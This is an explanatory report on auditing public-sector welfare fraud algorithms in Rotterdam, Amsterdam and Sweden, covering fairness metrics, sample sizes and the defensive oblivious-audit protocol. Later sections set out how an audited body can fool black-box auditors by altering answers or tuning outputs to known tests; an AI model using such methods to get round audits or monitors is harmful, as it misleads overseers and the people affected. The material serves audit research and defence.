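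This also exposes a weakness in the seven-level scale of access. The scale puts the true outcomes at level 4 and the complete model at level 7, as though anyone who had the model would have the outcomes too. In Rotterdam the journalists had the model without the outcomes. (In a later investigation in Sweden, they had outcomes and no model.)

Lighthouse Reports notes that the fairest comparison would use people whom the city had picked at random. The journalists did not know which people those were, so their findings would also have left some questions open.

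The journalists published their code and an artificial version of the data, and others have used them. In *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) tried to reduce bias in similar models. Without verified fraud records, Versluis could measure which profiles filled the top tenth, but not whether the models were accurate.

Outcomes matter less when deciding which facts about a person a city should use at all. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) gives an independent committee's advice on this question. The committee would allow a city to use age and missed appointments, but not sex, postcode, number of children, visits to a psychologist or a caseworker's view of how assertive someone is. It also considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people the model selects. The committee accepted age in principle,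 but 52 young people are still too few for a model to learn from.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions, and that it had changed the selection of variables four times before it gave up the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam's model and the tests by proxy

When the journalists asked Amsterdam for similar material in 2023, the city immediately sent all of it. It was developing a model called Smart Check to pick out new welfare applications that an investigator should look at. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and it wanted to show that such a system could be fair.

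Smart Check is much easier to understand than Rotterdam's model because it is an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so an official can see what raised a particular score. Smart Check has 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city deliberately left out sex, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

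To check whether the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally, the journalists needed to know what had happened to real applicants, but European data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records. They therefore wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, returning only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports calls this a "remote access regime" and believes it was the first of its kind. The totals showed how many decisions were correct and wrong by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, at several stages of the project.

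For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ people who did not merit investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was far more likely to flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch. This is a real example of the conflict that Chouldechova's identity describes. The percentages imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones merited investigation. Amsterdam's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so these cases must have included an unusually high share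 of problems, and ordinary applicants would not have faced the same error rates.

Amsterdam chose the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and thought the false discovery rate had more to do with efficiency. By its chosen measure, the model was about 30 per cent worse for non-Dutch applicants.

### From a passed test to a failed pilot

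Before using its welfare model on live applications, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Someone with a non-Western nationality was almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as someone with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written with MIT Technology Review and Trouw, reports that the model also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were biased in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

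The city tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data, so that some cases counted more than others when the model was trained. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among applicants who hadn't, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western nationality and meriting investigation.

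After this, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

The model had passed internal tests, which suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed it. In 2023 the city began a pilot in which the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications over several months.

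In the pilot, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The share of investigations likely to find something barely changed.

The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold suited the training data but was too low for live use. More than half the training cases had merited investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applications. The city could have raised the threshold. The journalists found the reversed bias harder to explain.

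Chance may have played a part, since 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing error rates between men and women. Suppose 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The women would have been wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but a gap at least that large would arise about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike.

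The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

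In November 2023 the alderman responsible stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who were also biased according to the city's own analysis.

The earlier test may well have been correct for the applications it covered. But the result of a test before deployment depends on who applied that year, where officials set the threshold and how staff judged the cases, and any of these can change. An auditor who approved Smart Check in the spring of 2023 would have needed the pilot data to discover that the result no longer held. The public could still be misled by the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register. The entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than the old method and selecting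 cases better than staff do.

### Trusting totals from the audited body

The arrangement in Amsterdam protected applicants' privacy and gave the journalists the outcomes they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city's calculations. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or invented figures. The journalists saw no sign of this, and the totals largely agreed with unpublished internal reports, though those also came from the city.

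Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate its division of the cases into training and test data, which makes it harder to confirm that it had kept the two apart. The results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same. Even an honest agency can therefore supply unreliable figures if it has kept poor records.

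Outsiders can partly check such totals. For example, the wrong flags for men and women should add up to the same number as those for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, if both sets of totals cover the same people. This check would catch mistakes but not carefully fabricated totals. Rotterdam's abandoned basement plan would have required less trust, because the journalists would have run the tests themselves and left with only the totals. They would still have relied on the city to load the right data. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust whoever runs the calculation.

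Auditors can also get part of the data from a source other than the agency they are examining. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit examined a system that selected students for checks on their grants. The national statistics office supplied the totals by country of birth and origin, so the agency did not control them, but the agency supplied the data that its algorithm had processed.

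## What can black-box testing show?

The journalists in Rotterdam obtained the model file, but few outsiders do. Without it, outsiders can still test a system by sending it cases they choose and noting the outputs, or by analysing records of real decisions and what investigators later found. Both are black-box testing. The first requires access to the running system, and the second requires someone to keep the records and hand them over.

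### Testing with invented cases

People used test cases to detect discrimination before governments used algorithms. Campaigners against housing discrimination sent two people with similar incomes and references but different skin colour to the same landlord, and recorded which one the landlord offered the flat. Researchers tested employers in the same way with pairs of job applications. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, cites a comparison of 97 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring. The journalists in Rotterdam used the same method when they changed one trait and kept the others constant.

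The method can also be used to test officials. In *Likabehandling i kontrollfunktionen* (2023), IAF, the Swedish body that supervises unemployment insurance, used vignettes (short descriptions of invented people) to test whether the public employment service treated jobseekers equally when monitoring them. It found no differences between groups, according to Riksrevisionen. This is only partly reassuring, because people who know a case is invented may take more care over it.

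A black-box tester may have a precise rule to check. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, give the example of a flight search site that claims to sort its results by price. A single pair of flights in the wrong order disproves the claim. A tester who has no such rule and wants to know how the site ranks flights has to send many queries, use the answers to build an imitation of the algorithm, called a surrogate, and then study the surrogate. Under French law, which the article takes as its example, a breach of a precise rule is easier to use in court than conclusions drawn from a surrogate. In both cases, testers risk prosecution if neither the law nor the operator has given them the right to audit.

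Outsiders can seldom query a government system. Anyone could ask New York City's MyCity chatbot questions, but a welfare risk-scoring model usually takes its inputs from the agency's own records, and outsiders can't add test cases to those. Filing a false claim as a test could be a crime. Testers therefore need the agency's cooperation, a legal power or a copy of the system. Lighthouse Reports has published a web app that reconstructs a Dutch welfare-fraud scorecard and lets users test any cases they like. The results apply to the original only if the reconstruction is accurate.

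Even with access, a good test is hard to design. Rottembourg, who works on black-box audits at the French research institute Inria, lists four requirements. The queries must represent how people use the system. The operator must not be able to recognise them as tests, because it could then change its answers. The queries must also cover enough cases to catch serious harm, but be few enough not to disrupt the service.

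### How many cases a test needs

The last two requirements conflict. Suppose a system flags 10 per cent of men and 13 per cent of women. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, chance could easily hide or reverse the gap.

Statisticians usually set two standards for such a test. At 5 per cent significance, the test will report a gap that does not exist only 5 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent power, it will detect a gap of the stated size 80 per cent of the time. If the tester samples *n* people from each group, and the true flag rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the observed gap varies from sample to sample by a typical amount called the standard error:

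standard error = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

For rates of 10 and 13 per cent, the top line is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.2031. An observed gap counts as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all samples would fall short of the mark. To get over it 80 per cent of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.03 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

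*n* = 2.80² × 0.2031 / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 people in each group

For a gap half that size, between 10 and 11.5 per cent, the numerator is 0.1918 and the gap is 0.015, so *n* is about 6,700. Halving the gap nearly quadruples the required sample because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Many agencies have fewer cases than that. In the invented city, with 1,000 claimants in each group, a test would detect a real gap between rates of 10 and 13 per cent only about 56 per cent of the time. A comparison of false positive rates would detect a gap even less often, because it leaves out everyone whose claim contains errors.

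A tester who can submit matched pairs needs far fewer cases. If changing only the applicants' sex raises the flag rate from 10 to 13 per cent, the change must alter the result for at least 3 per cent of them. Testing about 100 random pairs then gives a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered result. If the system always gives the same answer to the same case, one such result proves that sex matters, though 100 pairs are too few for a good estimate of how often. One altered result would not be proof with human caseworkers, who may judge the same file differently on different days.

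Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a system goes wrong in one case in 10,000, perhaps when an applicant has an unusual combination of circumstances. Each random test has a 0.9999 chance of missing the fault, so *n* tests all miss it with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 tests

An agency that decides a million cases a year would make this mistake about 100 times a year.

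The same reasoning limits what a clean result means. Le Merrer and colleagues write that if *N* queries reveal no violation, the rate of violations is typically below 1 in *N*. This is too optimistic as a guarantee, because *N* random tests would miss a fault with a true rate of 1 in *N* about 37 per cent of the time. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 in *N*, and even this holds only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the system handles in practice. But a tester who knows where to look, perhaps from an applicant's complaint, may find a rare fault at the first attempt.

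### How journalists obtained Sweden's records

Auditors who use records of real decisions don't have to invent realistic people, but an agency can refuse to release the records. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays temporary parental benefit to parents who stay home from work with a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to score applicants and choose some for investigation. In October 2021 Lighthouse Reports asked the agency for information about its risk-scoring algorithms, and the agency refused.

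Over the next three years the journalists, working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, sent dozens of requests and went to court twice. The agency rejected nearly all the requests. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts that the agency would not say how many people a model had flagged, or whether it had trained its models on random samples, because it thought fraudsters could exploit the answers. When the journalists eventually asked for information they knew was already in the agency's annual reports, the agency told them it was confidential.

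The journalists got their data from the Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), which supervises the agency. ISF had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the analysis. ISF released the underlying data when the journalists asked for it, although the agency had refused to hand over the same dataset.

The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The data show whether each investigation found a mistake in the person's application. The dataset came in five versions, each with one personal characteristic: sex, birth abroad, foreign background, income or education. Under the Swedish definition, someone has a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.

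### What the comparisons found

Lighthouse Reports compared how often the model flagged people in each group, how often it flagged people who had made no mistake, and what share of its flags led to the discovery of a mistake.

| Comparison | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of a wrong flag for people without mistakes | Reliability of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 times as high for women | More than 1.7 times as high for women | 1.08 times as high for men |
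| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times as high for foreign background | 2.4 times as high for foreign background | 1.20 times as high for foreign background |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.31 times as high without a degree | More than 3 times as high without a degree | 1.19 times as high without a degree |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 times as high below the median | More than 3 times as high below the median | 1.09 times as high below the median |

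These ratios compare small risks. About 977,730 people applied for the benefit that year, so 5,082 flags is roughly one applicant in 190. Because it flagged so few people, the model missed nearly all the mistakes in every group, though it missed slightly more of those made by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners. To check whether the differences were due to chance, the journalists drew 10,000 new samples from the data, in which the same person could appear more than once, and counted how often each difference changed direction.

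The results for background, education and income resemble those from Amsterdam. The model flagged more innocent people in the disadvantaged group, but its flags for that group were also right more often.

Women fared worse on both measures. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men, so a difference in base rates does not explain why the model flagged them more often.

Criminologists have applied similar reasoning to the Swedish police, in a study of drug suspects cited by Riksrevisionen. Among suspects whose mothers were born in Africa or south-west Asia, the authorities dropped about 30 per cent of cases on the grounds that no crime had occurred, compared with about 15 per cent among those whose mothers were born in a Nordic country. If suspicions about one group prove unfounded twice as often, officers may be acting on weaker evidence for that group. By this reasoning, the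 Swedish model set a slightly lower bar for women, but not for people with a foreign background. The inference is not certain, because an average mixes obvious cases with borderline ones, and only the borderline cases show where the bar is.

The journalists also tested whether the model spread the burden of investigation fairly. By their definition, each group's share of the people the model flags should match its share of the people who make mistakes in a random sample. ISF had used a similar measure, which compared each group's share of the mistakes found in the random sample with its share of the mistakes found using the model. By both measures, the model placed too much of the burden on women, people with a foreign background, people without a degree and people on lower incomes.

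### Why the random sample was indispensable

If the journalists had received only the 5,082 cases the model selected, they could have calculated the last column of the table but not the other two. They would have seen that flags were more reliable for people with a foreign background, people without a degree and people on low incomes. They might have concluded that the model was, if anything, lenient towards these groups.

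To calculate flag rates they also needed to know how many people in each group had applied. Men made up 43.94 per cent of the random sample, and applying that share to all 977,730 applicants gives an estimate of about 429,600 men. The false positive rate also depends on how many of those men had made no mistake:

false positive rate for men = men wrongly flagged / (429,600 × share of men in the random sample without mistakes)

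The cases that the model selected cannot supply that last share, because the model chose them for looking suspicious.

The random sample was fairly small, with about 460 men and 587 women. If roughly a fifth of the applications contained mistakes, as the agency found in a separate random sample, a sample of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 7 percentage points or more between the sexes. The finding that women made no more mistakes is therefore compatible with a modest difference in either direction, but an earlier experiment supports the finding. *Excess use of temporary parental benefit* (Engström, Hesselius and Persson, 2007) used a randomised experiment from spring 2006 to estimate that 19 per cent of women's total use of the same benefit, and 28 per cent of men's, was claimed without entitlement.

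Agencies sometimes stop drawing random samples. The Social Insurance Agency also compensates employers for high sick-pay costs and uses a risk profile to choose which of these payments to check. In 2019 it rejected 80 per cent of the 789 cases the profile selected and 39 per cent of 480 random ones, which suggested that the profile worked. According to *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), a review of the scheme, the agency dropped the random checks in 2020, partly because of a backlog of other work. It then acknowledged that the profile was hard to evaluate without them, and resumed them in 2023.

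That scheme also shows how misleading outcomes can be. The agency rejected 188 cases in the random sample, 76 per cent of them because the employer had not answered a request for more information. Without those rejections, the rejection rate would have been about 9 per cent instead of 39. An auditor who treated every rejection as a wrongful claim would badly misjudge both the employers and the profile.

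### What stayed hidden

In Sweden, the journalists had data on outcomes but no access to the model, the reverse of the situation in Rotterdam. The agency refused to disclose the model's code or even its input variables, so the journalists could measure the disparities but not explain them.

Women may have been flagged more often because they use the benefit more. Men took 38 per cent of the benefit days in 2018, according to Försäkringskassan's *Social insurance in figures 2019* (2019). If the model gave higher scores to parents who claimed more days, it would flag more women without using sex as a variable. The data could not confirm or rule this out. A tester with access to the model could have changed the number of days and checked whether the score changed.

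The journalists also could not analyze combinations of traits, because each version of the dataset contained only one characteristic and they could not link the versions. They therefore could not tell whether women with a foreign background fared worse than the separate figures suggest. The data were also old, and the agency refused to provide later figures. By September 2025 it had stopped using a machine-learning model for this benefit, according to *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), a decision by the Swedish data protection authority (IMY).

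The records also did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. However, Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023) estimated that the agency had wrongly paid out 1,394 million kronor of this benefit in 2021, and that 57 per cent of the amount caused by claimants' errors was intentional. Lighthouse Reports found that the agency's estimates of fraud came from a random sample in which caseworkers had not examined anyone's intentions. The agency counted an application as fraudulent if it contained two or more wrongly paid days. That rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent. A threshold of four days would have cut the share to just over 6 per cent. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two.

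Court records suggest that proven fraud is much rarer. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Fraud is hard to prove, so these figures do not establish how much of it occurs, but they give little support to a threshold of two wrong days.

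### The agency's own fairness test

After ISF's criticism, the agency designed its own procedure for checking whether its models treated groups equally. The journalists obtained a description of the procedure through a freedom-of-information request. The agency confirmed that it used the procedure but would not share any results, so the journalists applied it to the 2017 data themselves.

1. The agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people whom the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the check ends there.
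2. For a group that fails, the agency compares its share of the people selected with its share of the people in whose applications the model correctly predicted mistakes. The group fails if these shares differ by more than 10 percentage points.
3. If a group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The model flagged some groups around three times as often as others, yet only people with higher education failed the first step. They failed because their share had halved, but they passed the second step, so the model needed no adjustment under the agency's rules.

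The limits in the first step are very wide. Men made up about 44 per cent of the random sample, so their share of the people selected could fall to just over 22 per cent before the model failed. At that point, women would make up nearly 78 per cent of those selected, and each woman would be about 2.8 times as likely as each man to face an investigation.

The second step is also easy to pass. A group that makes up half the people selected would fail only if it accounted for more than 60 per cent of the correct flags. Flags would then have to be more than 1.5 times as reliable for this group as for everyone else, and the largest such ratio in the Swedish data was 1.20. Neither step measures how often the model wrongly flags people who have made no mistake, and the procedure does not examine combinations of traits.

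### Does it matter who makes the final decision?

This time the agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that wrongful selection was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This argument has some force, since a careful investigator can clear a parent whom the model flagged by mistake. The data also cannot show that the agency wrongly refused anyone the benefit, because they cover only who was investigated and what the investigation found.

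An investigation can harm people before anyone makes a decision. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes delayed payments and parents who could not afford essentials. The applicants with the highest scores went to fraud investigators. David Nolan of Amnesty International said that people flagged by such a system are "treated with suspicion from the start". Being checked may also change how parents behave. In *Self‐screening Effects of Monitoring*, Häkkinen Skans and Johansson (2018) studied random checks in the same Swedish benefit and found that parents who were checked were less likely to apply again soon. Some may have stopped making unjustified claims, while others may have given up money they were entitled to.

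The argument also assumes that the human investigators do their work well. ISF reviewed fraud investigations from 2024 across the agency's benefits, including cases that no model had selected. Försäkringskassan's reply, *Svar på ISF-rapport Kontrollutredningar vid misstänkta bidragsbrott* (2026), summarises the criticism. ISF found weak documentation and poorly explained decisions, and thought investigators had paid too little regard to privacy, for example when they visited homes unannounced. It also questioned whether some inquiries were lawful and impartial. The agency replied that it had already taken steps to improve. Investigators must now record why they consider an unannounced visit necessary and that the person agreed to it.

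Even faultless investigators could not correct an unequal selection, because they never see the people the model passes over. The agency's procedure for checking selection also fits poorly with its claim that selection does no harm. When the journalists asked why it had created the procedure, the agency answered that doing so was "appropriate".

The agency could at least check whether its final decisions are fair by comparing them across groups. Riksrevisionen reports that the agency has occasionally compared refusal rates for people born in Sweden and people born abroad, but never to check whether the differences indicated ethnic discrimination.

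## Can an audited body deceive its auditor, and does deeper access help?

Rottembourg's condition that an operator must not recognise test queries is hard to meet in an official audit. The audited body usually knows who the auditor is and when the audit is happening, and it often runs the connection the auditor uses to send queries. It could therefore give the auditor different answers from those real applicants get. This may happen unintentionally, for instance if staff connect the auditor to an old version of the model.

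Public bodies have misled investigators before. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported on how the Tax Authority had used second nationalities when checking benefit claims. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) quotes the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying "We were misled several times." The Tax Authority had at first denied keeping a register of people with dual nationality. Audited bodies can therefore mislead a regulator's formal investigation as well as a black-box test.

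*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a commercial case that Reuters uncovered. Japanese regulators looked for scams by searching Meta's public library of the ads on its platforms. Meta tracked their searches and removed the scam ads those searches would have found, instead of screening all its ads, so its platforms looked cleaner to the regulators than to users.

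### Why outputs alone may not reveal it

An auditor who has only the answers that the audited body sends her can't tell whether answers that meet the fairness standard are honest ones from a fair system or altered ones from an unfair system. The two sets of answers can be identical, so no analysis of them will help. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any audit that relies on a single source under the body's control. More queries don't help, because the extra answers come from the same source. The earlier calculations of sample size all assumed that the answers were true.

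A body can also answer truthfully and change its system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far the gap between two groups could then widen without contradicting any answer that the auditor had checked. In the worst case, the increase is at least:

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

*N* is the number of people whose result would widen the gap if it changed, *B* is the number of answers the auditor checked, and *s* is the size of the larger group. In the invented city, which flags 15 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, *N* is 850. If an auditor checks 400 people, chosen as well as possible, the gap can still grow by (850 − 400)/1,000, or 45 percentage points. The formula assumes a system that can give any answer to anyone. Verma and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers and found less room for change, which shrank as the auditor checked more cases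 but did not disappear.

### Comparing the answers with a second source

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend comparing the body's answers with a source it does not control. This can be what ordinary users see on an online platform, or it might be the decision letters claimants received from a government agency.

The two sources seldom match perfectly, even when the audited body is honest. For example, the body's data may state an applicant's sex while the second source gives only a first name, from which the auditor has to guess. The auditor therefore estimates how many mismatches to expect and sets a threshold that an honest body would rarely exceed. She needs to base that estimate on independent data, such as a census, because the body could influence the threshold if it supplied the figure.

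In a simulation with census income data, the auditor guessed people's sex from their first names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time. The audited body altered just enough answers to appear fair. The auditor used 127 of her 750 queries for cross-checks, which gave her a 70 per cent chance of catching the deception.

Other proposed defences use what the auditor already knows. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), the auditor holds the body to every answer it has given and uses those answers to choose her next question. She then works out how much the result could vary among all the models that would have given the same answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a harder case, in which the body can recognise all the auditor's queries and sees them together before it answers any. An auditor with her own information about the right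 answers can still detect manipulation, as long as the body does not know exactly what that information is.

### The oblivious audit

Godinot and colleagues use cryptography to hide the auditor's questions. Their protocol, R²esPIR, has six steps:

1. The body and the auditor agree on a long list of cases, which should be representative of the people the system deals with.
2. The body runs its system on every case and stores the answers in a table.
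3. The body sends the auditor a digest, a short value calculated from the whole table. She can't read the answers from it, but it serves as a commitment, so the body can't change them later unnoticed.
4. The auditor secretly draws a random sample from the list. She includes a few check cases, whose real results she knows from another source.
5. She sends an encrypted request for each case in her sample. The body's computer applies the request to the table and returns an encrypted answer that only she can decrypt.
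6. She verifies that the replies came from the table the body committed to, calculates the gap between groups, and compares the check cases with their real results.

The fifth step uses private information retrieval. As a simplified example, suppose the table holds five answers and the auditor wants the third. She sends five encrypted numbers: 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The encryption lets the body calculate with these numbers without being able to read them. The body multiplies each number by the answer in the same position and adds up the results. Every term except the third is zero, so the total is the third answer, still encrypted. The body can't tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0, so it doesn't learn which answer the auditor received.

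Suppose the invented city's flag rates differ by 15 percentage points and the auditor allows 10. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, half from each group, the city would need only 10 false answers to hide the excess. In an oblivious audit, the list covers all 2,000 claimants, and the city must commit to its answers before the auditor chooses which 400 to examine. Fifty false answers would reduce the gap on the full list to 10 points, but a random sample would still show a larger gap about half the time. The city would therefore need to falsify more than 50 answers to be confident of passing.

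Godinot and colleagues give a formula for a margin that is sufficient:

margin = √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*)

Here δ is the risk of failing that the body is willing to accept, and *n* is the number of people sampled from the smaller group. For a 5 per cent risk and 200 people, the margin is 21 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap. But the formula is very cautious. A standard sampling calculation gives a margin of about 5.5 points, and with that margin the city would need about 105 false answers.

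More false answers make it likelier that a check case exposes one. If *m* of the *n* answers are false, and each of *k* check cases has a chance *q* of going unrecognised by the body, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

In the oblivious audit, *n* is the length of the full list. With 20 check cases and *q* = 0.8, the auditor has a 33 per cent chance of catching the city in the ordinary audit and a 58 per cent chance in the oblivious one.

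Detection improves because of the safety margin, not the longer list itself, since 50 false answers among 2,000 are the same share as 10 among 400. A city willing to accept a 50% chance of failing could drop the margin, and the check cases would then be no more likely to expose it than in an ordinary audit. The theorem establishes how many false answers would be enough to pass with a given probability, but does not prove that a body with fewer would fail.

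Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three public datasets, assuming that the body wanted to hide half of its gap. These are some of their results for an auditor with 50 check cases:

| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
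| COMPAS, by sex | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, by sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech detection, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The share of false answers roughly doubles in every row, partly because the calculation assumes that the body would erase its whole gap in the oblivious audit but only half of it in the ordinary one. It assumes this because the cautious margin was larger than the permitted gap in all these cases. A less cautious margin would give a smaller advantage.

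The number of check cases matters at least as much as the encryption. With five check cases instead of 50, the chance of detection in the first row falls to 11 per cent for the ordinary audit and 21 per cent for the oblivious one. In the last row, the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the cases. Hiding half of that gap takes so few false answers that either audit would almost certainly miss them.

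The encrypted exchange takes little time and data. With a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, one request took 1.09 milliseconds and used about 8 kibibytes of data. At that rate, 400 requests would take less than half a second. With a table of 8 gibibytes, a request took 3.6 seconds. These timings leave out the body's preparation, which includes running its system on the whole list and calculating the digest. They also leave out the auditor's search for check cases, which may well take the most effort.

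The protocol assumes that the auditor can require the body to take part. Even with encryption, the body knows the list and can falsify answers throughout it. The digest proves that the answers stayed the same during the audit, but not that the system in daily use produced them. If the list is unrepresentative, the audit reveals little about anyone who isn't on it. Where caseworkers make part of the decision, as they do in many welfare systems, an agency cannot easily produce thousands of extra answers.

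A stronger version would let the auditor run encrypted cases she chose herself through the model, without any shared list. Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive for now, because it involves encrypting every stage of the model's calculation and often adapting the model.

### The case for deeper access

None of these defences lets the auditor see inside the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to do so. As far as was publicly known at the time, outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems had been able to do little more than send queries.

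A tester who relies on queries may miss rare failures. Casper and colleagues pointed out that such a tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately, which makes it hard to trace a fault to its source. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. She can also look for evidence that a certain kind of failure won't occur. A limited number of queries cannot establish this without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues consider "outside-the-box" information equally important. Training data, code, documentation and internal test results, for example, can show where a bias came from and whether the developers handled it responsibly.

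Developers often object that auditors might leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could analyse a model remotely without being able to copy it, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Amsterdam's remote tests and Rotterdam's abandoned basement plan were similar arrangements. But they call even full access "necessary but not sufficient", because audits also fail for other reasons, such as auditors' own incentives.

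Cen and Alur (2024) were more favourable to black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They regarded it as the minimum for an informative audit, and pointed out that it works with any type of model and exposes less than deeper access does. They also wrote that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor's queries reach the system that makes the real decisions, which she often can't confirm from the outputs. They left open when an auditor needs deeper access.

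### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Cen returned to that question in November 2026 in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers varied three things an auditor might ask for: access to the model's internal values, the number of queries, and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and measured computing power by the size of the probe.

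The models under audit were small neural networks too. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only a model's yes-or-no prediction. At the next level, it also received the raw score behind the prediction. Higher levels added the values inside the network, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 models with gaps of different sizes and let the probes send four to 100 queries per estimate. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries.

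This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in a model's outputs. An auditor can count how often the model flags women and men, and her main difficulty is having too few cases.

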